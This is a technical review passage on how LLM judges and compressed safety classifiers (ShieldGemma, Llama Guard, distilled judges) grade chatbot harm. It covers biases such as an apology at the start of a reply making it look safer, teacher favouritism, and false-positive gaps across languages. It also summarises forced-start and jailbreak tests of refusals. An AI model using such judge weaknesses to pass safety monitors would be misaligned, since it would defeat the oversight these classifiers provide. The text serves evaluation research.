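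Each of the five specialized graders that Biskupski and Kleber tested did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general chat model. One of them, a 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, did about as well as guessing. But many of the tasks fell outside what these graders had learned to detect. Granite 3 Guardian, with 8 billion parameters, beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories within its intended use.

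### Small judges that match larger ones

Some newer small models agree closely with much more expensive ones. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, GPT-5-mini's scores correlated strongly with those of GPT-5 and two other judges. The cheaper model would have been a reasonable substitute for ranking replies, but a high correlation is not enough for reporting a rate. A judge that scores every reply one point lower than another correlates perfectly with it but passes fewer replies at the same threshold. The replies also answered questions about images, and a judge that grades those well may do worse on disguised harm.

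In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how well judge models assess safety. They collected 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators marked the safer reply in each pair. Eleven judges from five model families then made the same choice, with ties allowed.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also measured how easily superficial features swayed the judges. In one test, they added an apology to the start of every reply from one chatbot, changed nothing else, and recorded how far that chatbot's win rate moved. In another, they swapped the order of the replies. The table lists each family's larger model before its smaller one. A positive shift from order means the judge favours the reply shown first.

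| Family | Agreement with people | Shift from an apology, in points | Shift from order, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B, 8B) | 71%, 66% | 6, 12 | 18, 4 |
| Mistral (Large, 8x7B) | 68%, 65% | 1, 5 | −12, −1 |
| Claude 3 (Sonnet, Haiku) | 70%, 66% | 4, 10 | −16, −29 |
| Command R (Plus, R) | 62%, 62% | 1, −8 | 13, 0 |
| GPT-4 (4o, 4o mini) | 68%, 69% | 13, 12 | −15, −23 |

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's figures, the larger judge agreed with people more often in three model families, by 3 to 5 points. There was no difference for Command R, and GPT-4o mini had a one-point advantage, which is within sampling error, although the paper says at one point that smaller models do worse "universally". All the judges agreed with people only moderately, and none reached 60% agreement on self-harm.

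Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. An apology affected the smaller judge more in four families, although with Command R it counted against the reply. The order of the replies affected the smaller judge less in three families and more in two. GPT-4 Turbo, a large judge, was the most affected by apologies, with a shift of 15 points. When it compared a reply with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology, it almost always called the apologetic copy safer.

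Replacing a large judge with a small one from the same family can therefore change a safety result even if their overall agreement with people is similar. Suppose one chatbot apologizes before almost every reply, including the harmful ones, and its rival never does. Claude 3 Sonnet would give the apologetic chatbot an undeserved advantage of about 4 points, and Claude 3 Haiku about 10. If the rival is really 7 points safer, only Sonnet would rate it as the safer chatbot.

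The majority vote of the five smaller models matched people's choices 70% of the time, nearly as often as a panel of the larger models (71%) and Llama 3 70B, the best single judge (also 71%). Voting cancels some biases, such as opposite preferences about order, but it does less to reduce a preference for apologies, which most of the judges share.

### Easy and hard verdicts for GPT-4o-mini

How much a small judge can distort a finding depends on how clear-cut the replies are. Two 2026 studies used the same inexpensive judge, GPT-4o-mini, on very different material.

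Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests despite three kinds of attack. Before training, GPT-4o-mini rated between 4% and 47% of replies harmless, depending on the chatbot and the attack. After training on all three attacks, it rated 98% to 100% harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also checked a subset of the results.

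The improvement is large enough to withstand considerable error by the judge. If a stricter judge rated only 90% of the later replies harmless, the smallest gain would still be over 40 points. The claim that the defence is nearly perfect is less robust, because one harmful reply in ten is a poor record for a safety measure. Refusals are also among the easiest replies to grade, so a second judge's agreement on them does not show that it would agree on partial compliance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still be biased.

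*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the much harder job of rating simulated counselling conversations for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 or higher counted as a failure. The harm was often subtle, such as a counsellor going along with a client's false belief about a treatment or gently suggesting that the client was to blame. Human annotators agreed least about these cases, so a different judge could easily disagree about which ones were failures. *MHSafeEval* reports strong overall agreement between the model's ratings and human annotations.

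The study's design adds to the judge's influence. GPT-4o-mini also played the client and revised each conversation until, as judge, it gave a harm rating of at least 2, or until five rounds had passed. The eight chatbots' failure rates ranged from 53% to 87% on the first attempt and from 91% to almost 100% after revision.

Some of this increase must be real, since pressure over many turns does make chatbots more likely to fail. But each round also adds another chance that the judge will wrongly record a failure. If it wrongly gave a 2 to 10% of harmless conversations, five independent attempts would produce at least one false failure 41% of the time. After revision, all eight chatbots were within 9 points of one another, so a modest difference between judges could change their ranking.

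Cross-checking a judge on refusals therefore doesn't show that it grades counselling reliably, so an evaluator who wants to use a cheap judge for both tasks has to validate it on each.

### Isolating the effect of size

Most comparisons between small and large graders change several things at once:

| Comparison | What differs besides size |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (2B) and the HarmBench classifier (13B) | Model family, training, definition of success, form of the output |
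| Chat models with up to 70B parameters | Family, training, use of reasoning, pass mark |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Developer, training, model generation |
| Larger and smaller models within five families | Training, and in some cases architecture |
| Qwen3 with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters | Possibly training |

Commercial models are harder to compare by size because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. "Mini" in a name indicates a lower price, and the model may differ from the larger version in training as well as size. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest, for example, that small models may be more easily swayed by apologies because developers distil them from larger ones, which could reinforce this tendency. If so, the cause is the training method, and a small model trained differently might not have the problem.

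To isolate the effect of grader size, an evaluator would train several sizes of one model family on the same labelled replies, using the same method and numerical precision. The graders would then judge the same saved replies and give their verdicts in the same format. The evaluator would set each grader's threshold on separate data so that all had the same false-alarm rate, because otherwise a difference in strictness could be mistaken for a difference in ability. Repeating the test with a second model family would show whether the result was specific to the first.

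The safety rubric helped the larger Qwen3 judges and hurt the smallest, so any single prompt favours some sizes over others. An evaluator comparing judges that work from written instructions would have to do so twice, once with a shared prompt and once with the best prompt for each judge.

People must label some replies that no grader flagged, or the test cannot measure sensitivity. They must also label enough replies to estimate error rates separately for each chatbot. Telling a sensitivity of 0.95 from one of 0.85 takes about 140 harmful replies for each grader, or somewhat fewer if both grade the same ones. If 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, people would have to read about 1,400 replies from that chatbot. They could read far fewer by labelling every reply that any grader flagged and a random sample of the rest, as long as the analysis gives the sampled replies extra weight to account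 for the unread ones.

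## Distilled judges and compressed safety classifiers

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that distillation makes small judges easier to sway. This is hard to check for commercial models because their makers rarely explain how they trained them. It is easier to check for open judges that researchers have distilled from a named teacher.

### How to distil a judge

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) built *JudgeLM*, an early distilled judge, when GPT-4 was the usual judge and expensive to run. They collected 105,000 questions and instructions, took answers from 11 open models, and picked two answers at random for each question. They had GPT-4 score both answers and give its reasons, then fine-tuned Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these examples, which had cost about $4,000, and kept 5,000 for validation.

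JudgeLM scores both answers before giving its reasons, and the higher score decides the verdict. An evaluator who doesn't need the reasons can stop the output after the scores, which lets the 7-billion-parameter judge compare 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs. Zhu and colleagues also trained the judge on copies of the examples with the answers in the opposite order. With this training, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 73% to 79% in a small version of the experiment.

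On the validation pairs, the largest judge agreed with GPT-4 89.0% of the time. A version without the extra training methods reached 90.1%, which Zhu and colleagues note is higher than the agreement between humans on another benchmark, at most 82%. But the judge was trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgments, so its higher agreement doesn't show that it is right more often than people are.

A test with human labels is more informative. On the test set of PandaLM, an earlier distilled judge, the largest JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of verdicts, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, its teacher. The GPT-4 figure comes from the PandaLM paper, so a different prompt may explain part of the gap. Still, a student can plausibly beat its teacher, because any random errors in GPT-4's labels would partly cancel over 100,000 training examples. Errors that follow a pattern would not cancel, so the student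 can learn them.

### Errors that a student copies

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. The teacher flags 80 of them, misses 20 that are written as fiction, and raises no false alarms. One student reproduces every verdict, and another learns to catch half of the fictional replies:

| Grader | Harmful replies caught | Agreement with the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80 | – | 98% |
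| Student that copies every verdict | 80 | 100% | 98% |
| Student that catches half of the fictional replies | 90 | 99% | 99% |

A developer who selects for agreement with the teacher will choose the worse student. With two labels, a student's agreement score falls when it corrects one of the teacher's errors and rises when it copies one. A larger test set doesn't help if the teacher labels it too.

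*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), which distills small safety classifiers from Llama Guard 3 8B, avoids this problem by labelling its test set without the teacher. But the teacher had to run at 4 bits to fit on an 8-gigabyte graphics card, so any verdict that rounding flipped became a training label for the students.

The teacher was the best candidate tested, but its F1 score, averaged over categories of harm, was only 0.517. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard largely failed to produce labels for self-harm and sensitive information, so a student taught by it would have had little chance to learn those categories.

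Distillation may pass on errors more readily than correct answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that a teacher's wrong answers transferred disproportionately to the student, and that the imbalance grew as training relied more on the teacher. The study is about neural networks in general, so the size of the effect in judges is unknown.

### Judges that favour their teacher's replies

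A distilled judge could copy a preference for its teacher's own writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using judges based on Mistral-7B. For each of two datasets, AutoJ-pairwise and Preference Collection, they fine-tuned one judge on GPT-4's verdicts and written feedback, and another on GPT-3.5's for the same pairs of replies.

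The judges were tested on human preferences from MT-Bench and Arena-Human, and on a filtered version of the OffsetBias benchmark. In every pair in the filtered version, another model wrote the better reply and GPT-4 wrote the worse one, following instructions to go off topic, include errors or leave things out. A judge that always prefers GPT-4's reply scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | OffsetBias |
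|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.571 | 0.462 | 0.322 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 | 0.695 | 0.565 | 0.269 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 0.700 | 0.583 | 0.182 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 0.681 | 0.538 | 0.314 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 0.734 | 0.585 | 0.253 |

With either dataset, GPT-4 looks like the better teacher on the ordinary benchmarks but the worse one on OffsetBias. On the AutoJ data, it leads on MT-Bench by about five pairs in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance, and trails on OffsetBias by almost nine points.

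Favouritism towards a teacher model doesn't explain all of the low OffsetBias scores. Mistral-7B picked the worse reply 68% of the time before this training, and learning from GPT-3.5 also lowered its score. Since GPT-4 wrote all the bad replies, the benchmark can't distinguish a preference for GPT-4's writing from a tendency to favour polished nonsense from any source. Liu and colleagues also compared the GPT-4-taught judge with people on MT-Bench pairs that contained an ordinary GPT-4 reply, which is a better test of favouritism, and they report the bias there too.

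Two of the paper's examples suggest where the bias comes from. In one, GPT-4's feedback praised extensive citations and depth, which are typical of its own replies. In the other, a trained judge rewarded vividness and knowledge even though the reply was off topic.

To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the verdicts, Liu and colleagues retrained the judges only on pairs where both teachers gave the same verdict. On the AutoJ data, the GPT-4-taught judge still scored lower on OffsetBias than the GPT-3.5-taught one, 0.180 against 0.230. Since the verdicts were identical, this gap must come from the feedback or from chance. They conclude that biased verdicts also contribute, because the gap was wider before the retraining. But it narrowed only because the GPT-3.5-taught judge got worse, and on Preference Collection the gap grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

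Leaving out the teacher's reasoning may not help. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared judges trained first on verdicts alone with judges trained first on a teacher's reasoning, with the same reinforcement learning afterward. The judges trained on reasoning were less biased on that study's measure, and GPT-4o's reasoning worked best. Perhaps a teacher's explanations pass on good judging habits as well as its preferences.

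### What cleaning the training data recovers

Liu and colleagues' remedy, called AGDe-Judge, adds a cheaper "assistant" model that doesn't share GPT-4's preference for its own replies. The assistant labels the same pairs, and the pairs on which it agrees with GPT-4 serve to train an auxiliary model. For a question *q* with preferred reply *r*<sub>y</sub> and rejected reply *r*<sub>n</sub>, the auxiliary model then gives a margin

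$$t = \log\frac{M(r_y \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_y \mid q)} - \log\frac{M(r_n \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_n \mid q)}.$$

Here *M* is the auxiliary model and *M*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model for its training. If training raised the log-probability of the preferred reply by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the margin is 7. If it raised the preferred reply's by 4 and the rejected one's by 2, the margin is 2. Liu and colleagues keep examples with a margin above 5, reasoning that a verdict with a small margin is more likely to be wrong or biased.

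The assistant then lists the severe flaws in each reply and rewrites the feedback around them. Mistral-7B learns from the result. These are the OffsetBias scores with two different assistants:

| How the judge was trained | GPT-3.5 as assistant | Qwen2.5-7B as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4's data only | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| The assistant's data only | 0.269 | 0.360 |
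| Both sets of data, unfiltered | 0.194 | 0.335 |
| Average of the weights of the two single-teacher judges | 0.293 | 0.340 |
| AGDe-Judge | 0.391 | 0.373 |

The remedy more than recovers the 14 points lost by training on GPT-4's data. The resulting judge also beats the GPT-4-trained judge on five of six ordinary benchmarks. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, filtering the labels without rewriting the feedback reaches 0.274, and rewriting without filtering reaches 0.335.

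However, a judge with a score of 0.391 still prefers the deliberately bad reply 61% of the time. The score also depends heavily on the margin threshold. Changing the threshold from 5 to 0 or 10 lowers the score to 0.277 or 0.239, below the untrained model's score. Liu and colleagues seem to have picked the threshold using the same test results, so 0.391 may be too high.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, most of the improvement on OffsetBias comes from changing the teacher. A judge trained only on Qwen's data scores 0.360, and the full procedure adds 1.3 points. Here the full procedure mainly improves accuracy on ordinary comparisons, such as 0.608 against 0.565 on Arena-Human.

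### Chatbots and judges with a common teacher

Many chatbots are also trained on the output of larger models, so a judge's preferences can affect a comparison in another way. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting students against each other.

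For each student, let *a* be its win rate according to its own teacher and *b* its win rate according to the rival teacher. Li and colleagues' score for a pair of students simplifies to the average of

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

over the two. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged their Mistral students, the score was 23.6%. In an otherwise even match, that means each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62% and the rival about 38%, so the two judges would disagree about which student is better.

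The effect weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's replies | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A newer generation from the judge's developer | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. This doesn't prove that they were fair, because two judges with the same bias would also score zero. A high score is also ambiguous, since two judges may have different but defensible standards.

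Li and colleagues therefore also used human labels. GPT-4 wrongly preferred replies from models trained on its own output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred replies from their rivals. Prompting did not reduce this gap, but calibrating the judge on separate examples cut it to 7.3 points.

Judges did no better than guessing when asked whether they recognised their students, so asking them is not a useful check. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote a reply 82.4% of the time, so the students do have recognisable habits. When another model rewrote the replies to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

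A judge distilled from GPT-4 could favour a chatbot that also learned from GPT-4, which would be a form of differential error. The evidence for this is indirect. Liu and colleagues tested distilled judges on replies from the judges' teacher, and Li and colleagues tested full-size judges on replies from the judges' students, but neither study tested a distilled judge on a chatbot with the same teacher. Both studies also examined general quality rather than safety. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on writing, so the bias may affect verdicts on borderline harm more than verdicts on clear-cut harm.

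Evaluators often don't know which models share a teacher, but they can look for shared mistakes. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared 18 models on questions with known answers. Suppose two models each fail 10% of easy questions. If their errors are independent, both should fail the same question about 1% of the time. If this happens 4% of the time, the excess of 3 points suggests a shared weakness. Kuai and colleagues calculate this excess for each pair of models, allowing for each question's difficulty and giving easy questions more weight.

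Judges that shared more mistakes with a model tended to endorse more of its wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.51 on MMLU-Pro and 0.44 on a mathematics benchmark. Kuai and colleagues then gave less weight to judges that shared mistakes with the model being judged or with one another, which made a panel of judges 3.5 points more accurate than a simple majority vote. The method doesn't require knowing how the models were trained, but it does require questions with known answers, and two models could share mistakes in mathematics without making the same mistakes about harm.

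### Compressing a safety classifier for phones

Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 combines distillation with several other kinds of compression. Fedorov and colleagues built it to moderate conversations on phones, where a large model may not fit in memory. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, which takes up 2.8 gigabytes in the phone software they used, and compressed it to about 0.4 gigabytes.

- They pruned the network, which means removing parts of it. They cut the number of layers from 16 to 12 and the width of one part of each layer from 8,192 neurons to 6,400. To choose the layers, they compared each one's output with its input, since a layer that barely changes its input contributes little. (The paper says that layers with low similarity contribute little, which is the wrong way round.)
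- They rounded most of the weights to 4 bits during fine-tuning, so that the model could adapt to the rounding. They also rounded the inputs to these layers to 8 bits. Afterwards they rounded the embedding layer, which represents the input tokens, to 4 bits without further training.
- They removed all but 20 of the 128,000 tokens that the model could output, because its verdicts use no others.
- They fine-tuned it by distillation. The paper's introduction names Llama Guard 2-8B as the teacher, while its section on distillation names Llama Guard 3-8B.

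Here are the results on Meta's internal test set. "1B" is Llama Guard 3-1B, which starts from the same Llama model but skips the compression:

| Language | F1: 8B | F1: 1B | F1: INT4 | False positives: 8B | False positives: 1B | False positives: INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.873 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
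| Italian | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 3.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 2.3% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.860 | 0.798 | 0.844 | 6.0% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 3.4% | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The paper's introduction reports that the compressed classifier has a better F1 score and false-positive rate than the 1B model in English and five of the eight other languages. The table doesn't support this. Outside English, the compressed classifier's F1 score is higher in three languages and equal in one. Its false-positive rate is higher in six of the eight and equal in the other two.

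In German, the two small classifiers have almost equal F1 scores, but the compressed one flags more than twice as much harmless text. Its F1 can stay level only if it also catches more of the harmful text. If half of the German test set is harmful, the classifier's sensitivity must have risen from about 79% to 83%. Compression therefore seems to have made the classifier more likely to flag German text as unsafe, which an evaluator who looked only at F1 would miss.

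### Comparing languages with a compressed classifier

Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 English and 1,000 German replies from a chatbot whose replies are all harmless. At the error rates in the table, the compressed classifier would flag 84 English replies and 135 German ones, so the evaluator would report a harmful-reply rate 5.1 percentage points higher in German. The 8B classifier would flag 40 English replies and 32 German ones, which would make the chatbot look slightly safer in German.

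The compressed classifier could even hide a real problem in English. If 5% of the English replies and none of the German ones were harmful, it would flag only 13.0% of the English replies even if it caught every harmful one, compared with 13.5% of the German replies.

Compression can also narrow the gap between a classifier's false positive rates in different languages. The uncompressed 1B classifier flagged 9.0% of harmless English text and 1.2% of harmless French text, while the compressed one flagged 8.4% and 7.2%. An evaluator who switched from the uncompressed classifier to the compressed one could easily conclude that a chatbot had become less safe in French.

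The paper does not give the size of the test set, so we can't rule out that some of these differences are due to chance. If the set had 500 harmless texts in each language, the 95% interval for the 5.1-point gap between German and English would run from about 1.2 to 9.0 points. The German texts may also be harder to classify, although the 8B classifier did no worse on them than on the English ones.

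These results don't show which compression step caused the German false alarms. The 1B and INT4 classifiers differ in pruning, rounding and distillation, and the 8B classifier is also a much larger model. Fedorov and colleagues report the separate effect of distillation only as an overall gain of 1.3 points in F1 over ordinary fine-tuning. If that gain applied fully to English, the INT4 classifier would have scored about 0.891 without distillation, slightly below the uncompressed model's 0.899. To find the cause, the researchers would have to train versions that each leave out one step and report each version's false positives by language.

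Fedorov and colleagues recommend the 8B model to developers who have the computing resources to run it. On a phone, a false alarm blocks one harmless reply, and a developer may accept more false alarms to get a classifier that fits in memory. An evaluator who uses the same classifier to compare languages adds up all the false alarms and may report them as harm.

### Meta's later classifiers

Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and also reads images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page presents it as a replacement for the larger Llama Guard 3 models, but says the 1B model "still holds value" on devices such as phones. SecurityWeek reported that Llama Prompt Guard 2 came out at the same time. That model looks for attacks in a chatbot's input, according to Meta's *Prompt Guard* page, so it can't measure whether replies are harmful. Other developers still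 make small classifiers. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes one with 3 billion parameters that outperforms models up to seven times its size.

According to the description NVIDIA hosts, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, removing the 16 specialised components from each expert layer and keeping the one shared component. In Meta's tests, the model caught 69% of harmful English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Its averages across seven other languages were 43% and 3%.

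At those rates, a chatbot that gives harmful replies 10% of the time in every language would appear to do so 16.8% of the time in English and 7.0% of the time in the other languages. This error would make English look worse, whereas the phone classifier's error made German look worse. The rates are rough because Meta averaged the English results over categories of harm and the other results over languages.

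Error rates from one test set may also be far off on another. Llama Guard 3-8B had an English F1 score of 0.939 in Fedorov and colleagues' tests, but only about 0.53 in Meta's tests for Llama Guard 4. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which removes parts of chatbots to make them safer, used Llama Guard 4 as its judge and cited the 11% false-positive rate. Yet the judge flagged only 0.67% of one chatbot's replies after pruning. Correcting that figure with Meta's published error rates would give a harm rate of about −18%, which is impossible. The classifier must have raised far fewer false alarms on these replies than on Meta's test set, perhaps because many of them were plain refusals.

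## Two safety studies whose results depended on the judge

Two studies from 2026 measured how quantization affects chatbots, and in both, the size of the effect depended heavily on which judge graded the replies. In the first, Ege Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the main judge was itself a 4-bit model. The second used large commercial judges, and one of them gave noticeably different results in a rerun.

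### A 4-bit judge for 4-bit chatbots

People who run a chatbot on a laptop usually run a 4-bit copy of the model its developer tested. To find out whether such copies still refuse the same requests, Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. The main test used 562 harmful requests. For each one, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. This "forced start" tests how easily a model's refusals can be overcome.

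A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B then judged whether each reply complied with the request. Full and partial compliance both counted as harmful. The second judge was Llama Guard 3, also quantized. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version of the model had written each one.

Here is the change in the share of harmful replies from the 16-bit original to the 4-bit copy, in percentage points:

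| Source of the labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Qwen judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Human | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

All three sources show that Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful, and none shows a significant change in the other two models. But they differ on the size of the increase. According to the judge, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose by about a third, from 18.0% to 24.2%. The human labels imply a rise of about two thirds, from roughly 29% to 48%.

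The human estimate of 19.4 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two versions different verdicts, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had rated neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 pairs therefore represents almost 16 prompts and counts for 2.8 points. The 101 pairs contribute only 4.4 points to the estimate, while a net difference of about five pairs among the 25 contributes 14. If two of those five had shown no difference, the estimate would have fallen below 14 points.

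The direction of the difference is better supported. In 34 of the 101 pairs, only the 4-bit reply was harmful, while in 9 only the 16-bit reply was. This split would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally harmful.

### Why the judge found less harm

The judge agreed with the human labels on 78% of replies from Qwen2.5-3B, 81% from Llama-3.2-3B and 90% from Qwen3-4B. The κ values, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52. Kaya had set a minimum κ of 0.60 before collecting the labels, and the judge fell below it on two of the three models. Raw agreement was highest on Qwen3-4B, but κ was low because few of that model's replies were harmful, and two graders who call almost everything harmless would agree most of the time anyway.

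Most of the disagreements about Qwen2.5-3B were harmful replies that the judge missed. Across both versions of the model, the judge flagged 21.1% of replies as harmful, while humans labeled 38.3% harmful. Humans also labeled 86% to 92% of the flagged replies harmful, so the judge raised few false alarms, but it caught only about half of the harmful replies.

If those error rates were the same for both versions, the judge would shrink any real change to about 45% of its size, so a rise of 19.4 points would appear as about 9. The judge reported a rise of 6.2 points, so uniform bias could explain most of the gap. The judge may also have missed more of the harm in the 4-bit replies. The rate it reported was 63% of the human rate for the original model and 50% for the 4-bit copy, but the human estimates are too rough to establish a difference.

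Kaya attributes much of the undercounting to truncated replies. The experiment stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the replies from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached that limit. Many of them opened with something like a refusal, began to comply, and were then cut off. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones. So part of the gap comes from different definitions of harm, which more accurate grading would not remove.

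Truncation probably did not cause the rise itself. Among pairs in which both replies ended before the limit, the rise measured with the judge was 6.1 points, almost the same as overall. But there were only 33 such pairs, and the interval runs from −6.1 to 18.2.

### The missing 16-bit run

Kaya reports no run of the same judge at full precision, so we can't attribute the gap between 21.1% and 38.3% to the judge's quantization. Qwen2.5-14B might miss the same replies at 16 bits because of its instructions, the truncated replies or how it classifies harm. It might also be more lenient toward Qwen2.5-3B because both belong to the same model family. Kaya probably used a 4-bit judge to save memory, since all the experiments ran on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and the judge's weights would take up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits.

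To fill the gap, someone would have to grade the same saved replies with the 16-bit judge, using the same instructions. If that judge also rated about 21% of them harmful, rounding could not explain the undercount. If it rated about 38% harmful, rounding would explain nearly all of it.

The researcher would have to compare the results separately for the original chatbot and its copy. Suppose the 16-bit judge found harm in 15% of the original's replies and 27% of the copy's. The overall rate would still be 21%, but the measured effect of quantizing the chatbot would be 12 points instead of 6. Kaya withheld the replies because many are harmful but offers them to researchers on request, so this test is still possible. The test would not settle whether a half-finished reply should count as harmful.

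The judge's misses also weaken the finding that the other two models did not change. Kaya treated a change as negligible if its 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. Both models meet this standard by the judge's verdicts, but the intervals from the human labels are too wide to show whether either model does. A judge that halves every change makes the standard too easy to meet, since a real change of 8 points would be measured as 4.

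### What the 4-bit judge could still show

As a control, Kaya also tested 8-bit copies of the chatbots, which assign almost the same probabilities to text as the originals. The judge's verdict still changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The share of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points, and all three intervals include zero.

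Kaya attributes these flips to the many replies in the forced-start test that are close to the boundary between complying and refusing. For these replies, a tiny change in the chatbot can alter an early word and turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse. Even a perfect judge would then give a different verdict, so the flips don't show that the judge was unstable. To measure a judge's own churn, an evaluator has to keep the replies fixed.

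In a second test, the models answered jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. Quantization lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate by 10.3 points with the Qwen judge and 7.2 points with Llama Guard. The change was smaller with Llama Guard here but larger for Qwen2.5-3B in the forced-start test, so a fixed factor could not convert one judge's results into the other's.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect on the chatbots. Random changes to the weights, matched in size to the rounding error, did not, shifting the results by an average of only +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error reversed the sign of both estimates, though neither reversed effect was statistically significant by itself. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the specific rounding error.

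This result is about the chatbots being measured, but it makes the judge's verdict on direction more credible. The same judge graded every version, and a fixed bias would be unlikely to change sign along with the rounding error. Kaya did not test whether the judge's strictness depends on its own rounding error in the same way. If it does, two 4-bit versions of one judge could err in opposite directions.

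### Judging stereotypes in compressed models

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether quantized models endorse stereotypes more often in open-ended writing. In one benchmark, CEB, the model continues an article that opens with a stereotype. In another, MBTP, it writes advice, stories and posts about social groups in eight languages.

In the first version of the study, from July 2026, the main judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same family as the main model under test, Qwen3.6-27B. Claude Sonnet 5 provided a second opinion. Here is the share of answers that each judge counted as endorsing a stereotype, by the number of bits that the tested model used per weight:

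| Benchmark | Judge | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTP | Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| MBTP | Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| CEB | Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| CEB | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |

On MBTP, the rate rose by similar amounts under the two judges between 5.2 and 1.1 bits, by 3.6 and 2.8 points. In relative terms, however, it almost doubled under Qwen3-8B and rose by only an eighth under Claude. In a pilot with 80 items at each of two compression levels, two judges from outside the Qwen family agreed fairly well with each other, but Qwen3-8B's verdicts were uncorrelated with either's. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an article for policymakers, therefore warned that the claim that more compression means more bias "moves depending on which judge does the scoring".

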